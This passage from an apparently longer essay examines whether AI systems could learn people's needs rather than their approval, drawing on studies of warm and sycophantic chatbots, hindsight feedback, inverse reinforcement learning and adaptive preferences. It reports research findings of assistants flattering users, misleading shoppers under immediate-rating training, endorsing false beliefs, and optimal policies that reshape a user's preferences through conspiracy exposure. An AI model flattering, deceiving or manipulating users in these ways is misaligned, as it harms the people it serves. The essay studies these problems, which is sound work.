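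By contrast, attachment grew over the month. People became sadder when conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with warmer versions. People who had talked to the warm versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. So the system had partly created the preference it would then satisfy. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters.

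The researchers gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being before and after the month. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations).

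This study comes closer than the Claude study to testing ratings against needs, since company is on most lists of needs and the questionnaires cover it directly. It found a lack of benefit more than a harm. The sample represented the general population, and most participants were probably not badly isolated, so they may have had little unmet need for company. The average effect could also be near zero because some lonely people gained and others lost.

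On one measure, how helpful the model had been, participants rated the warm versions only 0.22 points higher than the cold ones. That difference is well within chance, and it stayed stable over the month. So part of the gap between approval and benefit may come from the question developers ask. "Was this helpful?" seems better to ask than "Did you enjoy this?", although people can be wrong about what helped them.

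### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about conflicts with other people. Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

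They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes, and did not depend on whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply.

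The experiments had no neutral condition. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people apologising more under criticism, rather than from harm done by flattery.

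The standard these experiments use is a bigger difficulty for the needs proposal. People need ties with others, and repairing a quarrel often protects those ties. But the researchers measured whether people intended to apologise and did not follow up on what happened to the relationship. They relied on the Reddit community to decide who was in the wrong in the imagined disputes. They acknowledge that its verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population and that their participants' answers probably reflect American norms. Whether someone should apologise for leaving a cousin off a guest list depends on what people in that family owe their cousins.

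The experiments show that people rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, regardless of who was at fault. The claim that agreement made their situation worse also depends on a premise about who should have apologised, which the researchers took from a social norm.

### Asking people later

If people rate answers too early, developers could ask them again once the consequences are known. Waiting weeks for each rating would slow training, so *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) proposes simulating the consequences instead. After the assistant answers, a language model describes what could plausibly happen if the user acted on the answer. The rater reads this description before scoring the answer, so they don't have to predict whether the advice will work.

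One test of the method used an assistant that helps people choose products. Training on immediate ratings could teach the assistant to mislead customers about whether a product met their requirements, because customers who hear good news are satisfied until the product arrives. In a study with human users, people advised by the assistant trained on hindsight ratings achieved their goals better and were more satisfied than people advised by one trained on immediate ratings, even though the training had used only simulated consequences.

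Shopping suits this method well because the customer's goal is clear and a bad purchase soon disappoints. The bride's diet is a harder case. Suppose the simulation shows that she lost the eight kilograms, felt faint during the ceremony and received compliments from her aunts. With hindsight, the rater learns about the faintness, which is an improvement, but also about the compliments. As with informed preferences, the bride may know all this and still approve of the diet.

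The method also relies on people finding out that they were wrong. In the Claude data, some conversations contained signs that users had adopted a distorted belief or acted on the assistant's advice. These users gave fewer thumbs-up than the baseline when the signs concerned value judgements or actions, but still gave more when the signs concerned beliefs. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy against them, and had ended relationships or lost money over it, mostly kept believing in it. They would probably give another good rating if asked a month later.

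The lower ratings for actions are less informative than they seem, because researchers selected these conversations partly for signs of regret, such as users saying that a message the assistant had drafted "wasn't me". Such conversations will naturally have poor ratings. The figures do not measure how many people acted on Claude's advice and were glad of it.

### The ideal behind the measure

Sharma and colleagues accept that their findings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. If people want someone else to decide, even after thinking it over, their thumbs-up is not a mistake, and the measure that counts their deference against the assistant may be flawed.

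The measure rests on an ideal. The researchers follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as guiding principles that hold across situations. They also adopt the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's emphasis on restoring people's capacity to sense their own values and act on them. They conclude that each person must discover her own values. Many people would disagree. A woman who asks her parents or her priest whether to leave her husband may think it sensible to follow their answer. Schwartz's own list of basic values includes tradition and conformity as well as self-direction, and societies rank these values differently.

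Under the paper's definition, if deferring to her elders is one of the user's values, she acts authentically when she does it, and the paper says that deference is not disempowering in itself. But the classifier has no access to her values, so it rates the conversation by its form. It gives the best rating to an assistant that helps her clarify her values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement, and worse ratings the more she relies on the assistant for verdicts. The classifier therefore applies the norm that people should decide for themselves, instead of using each person's own values as the definition requires.

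This would matter more if developers trained on such ratings, as the researchers suggest when they call for preference models that include empowerment. Assistants would learn to return decisions even to people who had good reason to delegate them. Since Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that language models already lean towards self-expression, the training would probably push them further from users who put tradition first. People can choose to ask for instructions and still have their need for autonomy met, so the problem would remain even if autonomy is a basic need, as the needs theorists Len Doyal and Ian Gough hold.

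Another objection to deferring to a chatbot, which does not rely on autonomy, is that its guidance may be bad. The woman's parents know her husband, will still be there if the marriage ends, and may tell her things she doesn't want to hear. An assistant that has heard only her side and tends to agree with whoever is talking is a poor authority, even for people who believe in authority. One could check this objection by looking at what happened to the people who followed the assistant's guidance.

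The researchers say immediate safety should come before the ideal of empowerment when a user shows signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or a threat to their safety. About one conversation in 300 showed such signs.

Without the ideal of autonomy, the evidence on regretted actions still counts against immediate ratings. Someone who sends a message the assistant wrote and regrets it instantly has overruled her earlier approval by her own standards, whatever they are. Her regret may still follow a norm, for example if she is ashamed of having been blunt with an older relative, so it doesn't prove that she had an unmet need. The companionship trial also survives, because its questionnaires ask how people feel and whom they can turn to, not whether they make their own decisions. (Loneliness does depend partly on how much company a person expects to have, which varies with custom.)

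False beliefs are the easiest harm to judge without relying on social norms, but this is truer of some than others. Claude sometimes endorsed false claims about vaccines and HIV, and a person who acts on these can become seriously ill in any culture. Imagined persecution that leads someone to cut off her family is similar. But the measure also covers conversations in which Claude confirmed that a user was a prophet or a shaman without suggesting professional help. In some communities shamans are recognised figures, and relatives would take someone with such a calling to an older shaman before considering a doctor. A rater who treats every such claim as a distortion is partly applying the beliefs of her own society. To apply a needs standard, she would have to ask whether the person was still eating, sleeping and safe.

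## Whether needs can be inferred from choices

Besides collecting ratings, a system could watch what people do when the consequences are real, since someone who goes hungry has a strong reason to eat. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. But behaviour depends on both what a person values and how she decides, and the program observes neither directly.

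### A woman who always eats last

In 2011 about a quarter of Indian households expected women to eat after the men, according to a national survey that Hathi, Coffey and colleagues (2021) cite in *When women eat last*. UNICEF's *Women's Right to Food* (2025) reports that men eat first in the households of about 30% of women in Delhi and almost 60% in rural Uttar Pradesh. The survey question, which the research organisation r.i.c.e. reproduces in *Women reporting that men eat first*, is whether the women usually eat with the men, before them or after them. The answers therefore show the order of eating, but not how much each woman eats or why she waits.

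Suppose an AI system plans meals for one such household. Every evening the woman could take a full share of four rotis (flatbreads) when the others eat. Instead she waits and eats the two that are left. At least three models explain this:

| Model | Value to her of two more rotis | Cost to her of not waiting | Assumption that would select the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small need: two rotis are enough | −1 (she would feel too full) | 0 | What people eat shows how much they need |
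| Constraint: she needs four, but her in-laws would be angry | +4 | −5 | People of similar size and workload need similar amounts, and nobody goes hungry willingly |
| Custom: she needs four, but cares more about keeping the custom | +4 | −5 | People of similar size and workload need similar amounts, and those who keep a custom value it |

The total value of taking a full share is −1 in all three models, so they all predict that she waits. If the system assigned them equal probability at the start, it will still do so after a thousand dinners. Allowing for some randomness in her choices doesn't help distinguish the models, because a Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choice rates whenever the differences in value between the options are the same.

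However, what the system should do depends on which model is true. If she needs little food, it should change nothing. If either of the others is true, she is going hungry, and the system might plan larger meals so that four rotis are left when her turn comes. Dealing with the in-laws' anger would also help her if that is what stops her, but perhaps not if she waits because she believes in the custom.

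### Why more observation does not settle it

Some of this ambiguity would disappear if the system saw her at her sister's house, where nobody minds when she eats. There she would take two rotis if she needs little and four if she needs more. This test assumes that she chooses sensibly given what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could learn without knowing how rational the person is.

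They give the system all the behavioural data it could want. It knows her policy, written π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, including dinners that never took place. It must split this policy into a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her reasoning and biases. A split fits the data if

p(R) = π

Every reward function R passes this test, because one can choose a planner that outputs π whatever R is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, even one on which she wants to starve.

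The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any split that fits can be used to compute π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. But several absurd splits are almost as simple as π, because a few extra lines of code can build them from it:

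- She values nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour anyway.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
- She values doing anything else, and always picks the action she values least.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible split gives the same policy. If −p is the planner that treats R as p would treat −R, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Under the constraint model, the woman wants food and peace with her in-laws and makes the best trade-off she can. In the reversed version, she wants hunger and quarrels and chooses as badly as possible. The two versions fit her choices equally well and are about equally simple.

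These results depend on using a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible splits are more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible split would have to quantify every human bias and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd splits, and even if they are wrong, it would give no basis for choosing between a sensible split and its reverse.

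A mistake could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, there is at least one reward function it cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

Any designer of a meal planner would reject the idea that the woman wants to starve, but the data are compatible with it, so the designer must be relying on an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative" for assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A normative assumption in this sense need not be a social norm. For example, "people dislike hunger" hardly depends on custom.

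Other assumptions do vary with culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways because they had different conceptions of a person. Observers from the two countries might therefore choose different models of the woman. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) warns that programmers may also build in assumptions without noticing, when they correct "obvious" errors or use value-laden labels that seem obvious to them. For example, a labeller who tags the woman's dinner as "generous" has almost chosen the custom model.

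Evidence about how someone reasons can help show what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win his money, or to lose to him because she hopes to seduce him. These motives give opposite reward functions, but either could lead her to stay in, depending on how strong she thinks his cards are. Someone who could see whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's manner might be able to tell which she wanted, provided they interpreted the steps correctly. An observer could also ask the woman what she thinks about as she waits. But her reply is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and she may answer differently when her mother-in-law is in the room.

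A system must assume some model of how people decide. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that any simple model will be wrong because the relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex to capture fully. They work out exactly how far behaviour may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward function becomes faulty. Some errors are therefore harmless, but a system that assumed a frightened woman was choosing freely would misjudge her need for food.

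### Preferences that fit the circumstances

The woman's preference may also have changed. Perhaps she wanted four rotis when she first married and no longer does. The philosopher Jon Elster explains such adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. On his account, being unable to reach the grapes unconsciously causes the fox to stop wanting them, and this makes the preference irrational. A learner that used Elster's test would need a history of what she wanted and what she could have. The test would still not show whether she needs more food, because Elster defines adaptation by its cause, without reference to well-being.

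Sen is concerned with the deprivation itself. He writes of deprived people who learn "to take pleasure in small mercies", in a passage quoted in the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns' chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, on LibreTexts. A learner that followed Sen would measure what the woman eats and how healthy she is, however satisfied she seems. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts from a list of capabilities, which are real options to do or be something, such as being well nourished. She calls a preference adaptive if someone does not want an item on the list because of injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit. A learner could apply her test only if someone first supplied the list.

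The philosopher Serene Khader objects to treating deprived people as irrational or passive. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed under conditions that do not support flourishing, and that the person might be persuaded to change under better conditions. She stresses that many choices that seem to fit this definition are reasonable bargains. In her example, a woman risks HIV infection because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband. The woman does not want to take the risk, but she depends on him for income and physical safety.

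Khader lists three mistakes that outsiders make. They treat a choice among bad options as what the person wants overall. They overlook trade-offs between different parts of a good life, as with the woman who risks HIV. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. A learner could avoid the first two mistakes by representing the options people had as well as the ones they took. The third is harder, because recognising that a different life is going well requires some standard of flourishing. Khader keeps her standard vague and minimal and has outsiders refine it in discussion with the people concerned.

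Her reviewer wonders why a rational choice made under bad conditions should count as an adaptive preference, since only the choice is bad. This distinction between preference and choice is useful for a meal planner, because the woman may prefer a full share and still choose half. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) makes a related objection, that the usual argument from adaptive preferences relies on a questionable concept of preference.

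It is not clear how common adaptation is. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a British cohort born in 1970, in which earlier deprivation and inequality strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. She also quotes the development researcher David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument. Large datasets can show whether aspirations differ by class, caste or gender, but Robeyns points out that researchers cannot always use such a pattern to "launder" the data. A learner might discover that women generally ask for less food than men, but this would not tell it how much a particular woman would have asked for had she not adapted. It should not necessarily disregard what she does ask for, either. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators dismiss adaptive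 preferences completely.

### Preferences that the AI changes

So far the meal planner has only observed, but an assistant that talks to the woman every day can also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this influence. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so she may judge the same event differently after θ changes.

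In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it −100. Having seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores further exposure at +100. Suppose that the AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given at the time:

R_θ0 at step 0 + R_θ1 at step 1 + R_θ2 at step 2 + …

Over three steps of exposure, this comes to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is always to expose him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, where the change from one to the other is deliberate and permanent. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, and the AI plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy will bring about the change.

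The easiest way to raise the satisfaction of the woman who eats last may be to make her content with two rotis. An assistant could praise her self-sacrifice every evening rather than try to persuade her in-laws to share. Her later choices would seem to confirm that she needs little food. Giving the assistant a short planning horizon doesn't solve the problem, because some influence works immediately, as clickbait does.

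Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's reward functions should count. All eight have flaws:

- Counting only her initial preferences can lock them in. If she has already adapted to hunger when learning begins, the system will preserve the adaptation.
- Counting only her final preferences, which they compare to standard training on human feedback, gives the system a free hand to change her.
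- Choosing one reward function as the correct one requires a normative judgement.

A needs standard belongs under the last of these. It would avoid treating the woman's new contentment as proof that she has enough food, but someone would have to justify it on other grounds. Even if the standard were correct, she could dislike the result, as happens in another of their examples, where an AI helps a man achieve his greatest ambition, to be a poet, and he hates the life he ends up with.

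ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight rules, lets the AI act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the outcome at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. It would probably do the same for the woman if one of her possible selves objected to any change in the custom, and she would stay hungry. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between excessive caution and difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They conclude this even though they assume the AI knows every reward function and how it changes, which no real system does.

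*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran (2026), accepts that AI will influence people's preferences and tries to regulate how it does so. It models preferences in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI should improve a person's well-being subject to five constraints. It should avoid setting the layers against each other, act in ways she will later endorse, limit how much and how fast it changes her, avoid worsening her factual errors, and preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants.

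To limit an AI's influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the AI with those expected under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. They cap the difference at each step and in total. This would stop an assistant from gradually talking the woman into wanting less food, but it would equally limit one that encouraged her to want more. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination.

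The AI should improve well-being, which includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so the AI has to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language, and the original inference problem remains. The paper is a theoretical sketch that leaves open how to measure the layers or set the caps.

### More information and more freedom

Informed preferences and hindsight feedback could correct the data if the woman wrongly believed that two rotis contain enough protein, but not if she already knows that she is underfed and waits to avoid a quarrel. To predict what she would choose with full information, a system would also need a model of how she decides. That model is the planner, which cannot be identified from behaviour.

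Another approach is to remove the constraint and see what she does. Assuming that she chooses sensibly, the three models make different predictions:

| Model | Usual family dinner | At her sister's, where the custom does not apply | At home, after the family says it no longer minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small need | Two rotis | Two | Two |
| Constraint | Two | Four | Four |
| Custom | Two | Four | Still waits, and eats two |

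This is a much better test than watching many ordinary dinners, but its weak point is the last column. A woman who has heard years of remarks may not believe that the family has stopped minding, and will keep waiting as though she valued the custom. She may also be so used to small meals that she eats two rotis everywhere and seems to need little.

Some real projects have tried to change the custom. *When women stopped eating leftovers*, by r.i.c.e., reports that from 2015 to 2017 the Freedom From Hunger Project in India promoted the idea that women should eat the same food as their families, at the same time. To use such a project as a test, researchers would need to record what the women chose after their families had really changed their minds. Otherwise, the women might only be following a new expectation to eat together.

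Preferences can also survive a large change in circumstances. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses poor women who still prefer being subordinate to men after gaining access to small loans. It argues that neither adaptive preference, as Nussbaum describes it, nor rational choice under constraint explains this well, and proposes an explanation based on people's need for recognition by others. If that is right, a woman who keeps eating last after the constraint is gone may be meeting a need for respect in a way her community allows. Her choice would then reflect both a need and a norm, and the test could not separate them.

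### Health as evidence

A person who needs four rotis will suffer on two, whatever they prefer. UNICEF reports that women in Indian households where men eat first are more likely to be underweight than women in other Indian households. This counts against the small-need model as a general explanation, since women who ate less only because they needed less should not be thinner. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the custom may be more common in poorer households, where everyone has less to eat.

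In a 2018 telephone survey of women in Bihar, Jharkhand and Maharashtra, Hathi and colleagues found that women who ate last had worse mental health, even after accounting for socioeconomic status. They suggest that poor physical health, a lack of autonomy, or both may explain the link. The explanation matters for a meal planner, because saving a woman a larger portion would help if the problem is hunger but do little if it is her lack of say in the household.

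Health data cannot distinguish the constraint model from the custom model, because her body responds to two rotis in the same way under both. But a system that aims at needs can know that she needs more food without knowing which model is right. The difference matters only when the system decides how to get her the food, and it can then treat the custom as a fact about her circumstances. This is an advantage over learning from preferences, but it comes from information about her body, and her choices add little. The advantage is also greatest for physical needs. To learn about needs for company, respect or autonomy, researchers mostly have to ask people how they feel, and Sen's point about small mercies applies to those answers too.

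### What stays constant across cultures

If customs vary across cultures and needs do not, whatever stays constant might be a need. Tay and Diener (2011) ran the largest test of this idea in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, using Gallup polls of 60,865 people in 123 countries. They checked whether people had food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, a sense of mastery, and autonomy. People whose needs were met reported greater well-being in every region. Food and shelter mattered most for how people evaluated their lives overall, while social support and respect mattered most for positive feelings. People also rated their lives more highly in countries where others had their needs met.

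In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2015), Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues studied three psychological needs: autonomy (a sense that one's actions are one's own), competence and relatedness (close ties with others). Among 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, with an average age of 20, each need contributed independently to well-being when satisfied and to ill-being when frustrated. The effects were similar in all four countries and no weaker among people who said they had little desire for these things. This is some of the best evidence that psychological needs differ from preferences, and that a system that learned only what people want would miss some of what benefits them. In *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* (2023), Martela and colleagues also found close connections between the three needs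 and well-being in 27 European countries.

These studies are correlational, so they cannot show whether meeting needs makes people happier or happier people feel more competent and loved. They also rely on people's own reports, and a local norm can determine who feels a need has been met. The woman who eats last may say she is respected because her family praises her as a good daughter-in-law.

Treating whatever is constant across societies as a need can miss real needs and can also count things that are not needs. Norms can be almost universal. In nearly every country with time-use data, women do more unpaid housework and care than men, but it would be wrong to conclude that women need more housework. Widely shared preferences also have causes other than need. Kazeev and Phan argue that evolution shaped human values for short-term survival and the cohesion of small groups, and that even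 coherent, widely accepted preferences can damage a modern society. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people everywhere organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security and achievement. This evidence shows what people care about, but not that they suffer serious harm without it. A narrow sample makes this error more likely, because a researcher who studied only communities where women eat last could conclude that the custom is universal.

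The opposite error is to miss needs that arise only in some conditions. A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin, but most people never do. A researcher can reasonably say that everyone needs health and that insulin is a satisfier, or a means of meeting that need, but the researcher has then chosen a level of description at which the need is universal. Many norms also become universal when described generally enough. For example, every society has rules about who eats when.

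A need can also be missing from the data because everyone in the sample has it met. No survey finds that people with more oxygen are happier, since nearly all respondents have enough. In a country where hardly anyone goes hungry, food may likewise seem to matter little for well-being.

Tay and Diener, and Chen and colleagues, avoided much of this trouble by testing needs that psychologists had already named. Their results are good evidence that those needs matter in many cultures. But the list of needs did not come from the surveys, so a system that used it would depend on the psychologists' definition of a need as well as on the data.

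## Definitions of basic need and the norms inside them

Psychologists who survey needs have to decide in advance what counts as a need, and philosophers have proposed several definitions that could guide them. If one of these definitions relied on no social norms, developers could write it into a value specification and use data only to learn each person's circumstances. But a system given a definition that contains a norm will follow that norm, however good its data are.

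A definition of basic need can use a norm to determine what counts as harm, which resembles encoding the norm. Alternatively, it can use the norm only as a fact about what will happen to someone who goes without something, which resembles conditioning on the norm.

### Whether every need serves a further end

If Barry is right that a need matters only as much as the end it serves, needs depend on society, as preferences do, because people take many of their ends from the society around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as conceding that in "core" cases the end is obvious and falls within a narrow range, such as health, but he did not think this affected his argument.

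In *Two Philosophies of Needs*, McLeod (2015) supports Wiggins's reply that avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means. He does so by distinguishing ends from outcomes. An end must belong to someone who has it, whereas an outcome can happen to anything. A plant without water is harmed even if it has no goals and nobody cares about it. Something can therefore be necessary for an outcome without serving anyone's purpose. This helps the needs proposal, because a need that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes doesn't depend on the customs that shaped those purposes.

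However, calling an outcome harmful still requires a standard. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, argues that "needs" works like "must". Both describe what holds in every possibility that meets some standard, and their meaning doesn't limit what that standard can be. "A bride needs to be slim" is true relative to her aunts' standard, just as "a bride needs food" is true relative to the standard of staying healthy. Fletcher thinks the most plausible standard for needs that matter morally is avoiding harm, but adds that this would make harm the more fundamental idea. That is fairly close to Barry's view.

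People who have never read these philosophers treat needs differently from tastes. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, describes an experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel in which participants divided grapefruit and avocados between two people. When participants saw figures for how much of a vitamin each person would get from the fruit, they overwhelmingly gave both the same amount of the vitamin. When the same figures described pleasure, the most popular division produced the most total pleasure, although one person got twice as much as the other. This is good evidence that the distinction matters to people, but it doesn't refute Barry, who could say that the participants cared more about health than about pleasure.

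### A brother and sister who cannot read

Literacy is a useful test of the definitions because people can live without it, yet lacking it can seriously harm them. Suppose a brother and sister grew up in a herding community where hardly anyone reads, and neither learned to. He stayed there, while she moved to a city where pharmacists, employers and bus companies put everything in writing.

Harry Frankfurt sorts needs by their relation to desire. Some needs exist only because of a desire that a person could give up, such as the brother's wish to read novels. Others serve a desire that the person can't give up, such as an addiction. The rest are independent of desire, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt gives special moral weight to the last two kinds, because a person is harmed only when needs of these kinds go unmet. On this view, the brother's need to read has no special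 moral weight, but the sister's probably does, because she could take the wrong dose of a medicine regardless of what she wants.

Social norms can enter Frankfurt's definition through desires that people can't get rid of. Custom can produce such desires, as addiction can, especially if Parsons was right that norms become part of people's motives from infancy. If the woman who eats last cannot stop wanting to keep the custom, then on Frankfurt's account she needs to keep it, and her need has moral force. A developer could avoid this problem by counting only needs that are independent of desire, but would then have to say that an addict in withdrawal has no weighty need for the drug unless going without it would damage her health.

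Wiggins's definition is more technical. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, sets it out in terms of possible futures:

A person needs X if she has X in every admissible future in which she is unharmed (and there is at least one such future).

An admissible future has the same past and laws of nature as the actual world, and is realistic given the economy and technology of the time. It also must not involve people in "morally (or otherwise) unacceptable acts". For example, someone needs money for shoes partly because stealing them is unacceptable. The words "or otherwise" allow social norms as well as moral ones. The word "unharmed" may bring in a further norm, because Wiggins lets the context set the standard of harm.

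The clause about unacceptable acts can change what a person needs. The woman who eats last would have enough food if she ate with the men, or if the family cooked more. If the clause excludes eating with the men because her village finds it unacceptable, and no other future feeds her, then she needs the family to cook more. If the clause excludes only acts that are really wrong, both futures remain, and she needs a full share in either way. A system that used the first version would plan as though nobody could ever break the custom, though it wouldn't reward her for keeping it.

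Under Wiggins's definition, the brother does not need to be able to read, since he has many possible futures in which he can't read and is unharmed. The sister needs to be able to read only if she has no such future, and she may well have one, because a neighbour could read her the labels. Wiggins gives moral priority to what he calls vital needs, which are bad to leave unmet, hard to change and almost impossible to meet with a substitute. Literacy has substitutes, so it is unlikely to be a vital need even for her.

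### Roles, forms of life and decency

David Braybrooke defines a basic need as something without which a person could not carry out four social roles: citizen, parent, householder and worker. The definition requires only a genuine choice to take on each role, so childless people still need what parents need. He compares several earlier lists and arrives at needs for a life-supporting environment, for whatever keeps the body intact (such as food, water, exercise and rest), and for companionship, education, social acceptance, sexual activity, recreation and freedom from harassment. On this definition, the sister needs to be able to read to hold a job and deal with officials, but the brother does not if herders in his community can raise children and vote without reading.

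The choice of roles depends on norms. Monks might omit "parent", and the herders might add "kinsman". The choice of each role's tasks depends on norms too. The family of the woman who eats last may think that a good householder serves the men first, and anyone working out what she needs as a householder would have to accept that view or replace it with another.

Len Doyal and Ian Gough avoid choosing roles by defining needs as universalisable preconditions for unimpaired participation in any form of life. They name two such needs, physical health and autonomy, and define autonomy as the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Intermediate needs connect these two to findings from social science, and include nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe surroundings at work and elsewhere, health care, security in childhood, close relationships, physical and economic security,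 education, and safe birth control and childbearing.

Whether literacy counts as a precondition depends on what "any" means. If it means every form of life, literacy is not a precondition, because the brother takes a full part in one without it. If it means whichever form of life a person is in, the sister needs to read. The intermediate needs suggest the second meaning, since they include "appropriate" education, and education appropriate to a city would include reading. Doyal and Gough also apply "appropriate" to health care, and it is the word most likely to bring in local standards. The need for clean water is easier to judge without knowing local customs.

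David Miller explicitly includes social norms in his account of need. He holds that a person suffers harm when she cannot live a minimally decent life in her society, and that social norms define what decency requires there. Basic needs, such as food, are the conditions for a decent life in any society. Societal needs are the larger set of conditions for a decent life in a particular society. Miller's example is literacy in technologically advanced societies.

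| Definition | Brother, among herders | Sister, in the city | Where a norm can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | No weighty need, unless he cannot give up the desire to read | Yes, if going without harms her whatever she wants | Desires a person cannot get rid of |
| Wiggins | No | Only if nothing can substitute for reading | "Or otherwise" unacceptable acts; the standard of harm |
| Braybrooke | No, if his roles don't require it | Yes | The four roles and their tasks |
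| Doyal and Gough | Probably not | Yes, as part of appropriate education | "Appropriate"; possibly "non-impaired" |
| Miller | No | Yes, as a societal need | "Decent" |

Suppose the sister gets a phone that reads any text aloud. She can now take the right dose of her medicine and follow written instructions at work. Her need to read would disappear or shrink on the definitions of Frankfurt, Wiggins and Braybrooke, which count the city's reliance on writing as a fact about her circumstances. It might remain on Miller's definition, because people in the city might still think an adult who can't read lives below a decent standard. His definition makes that opinion part of what counts as harm, which is much closer to encoding the norm. Doyal and Gough's answer would depend on whether "appropriate" education means education that works or education that people expect.

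### Objective needs that depend on convention

Miller argues that variation between societies doesn't make needs less objective or take away their moral force. A comparison with traffic supports his claim about objectivity. The British drive on the left only by convention, but a driver who keeps to the right in London is in danger, whatever he believes. Similarly, the sister can be wrong about whether she needs to read, and a researcher can find out whether she does by watching how people in the city live.

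This is a good reply to anyone who thinks needs are a matter of opinion, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to leave out contingent norms, because the rule of driving on the left is contingent too. Some standards of decency are also worse than arbitrary. If a society held that a woman who isn't slim cannot live decently, slimness would be a societal need there. Miller could reply that *minimal* decency requires much less than the bride's aunts do. That is probably true in most societies, but their norms still determine how much it requires.

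His basic needs look safer, since they have to be conditions of a decent life everywhere. If the norms of even one society allow a girl a decent life without schooling, schooling is not a basic need. Food remains one because people die without it, whatever their society considers decent. So the list would mostly contain biological necessities, but it could also include an unnecessary custom that every society happened to share.

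Doyal and Gough argue instead that a definition based on "any form of life" favours no particular one. The Stanford encyclopedia contrasts a Bedouin who claims to need camels and swords with a New Yorker who claims to need internet access and mass transit. Both have to be healthy and mentally competent to live as they do, so the argument is strong for health. It is also fairly strong for autonomy in Doyal and Gough's limited sense, since even a nun who promises obedience has to understand what she is promising. It would be much weaker if autonomy meant deciding everything for oneself.

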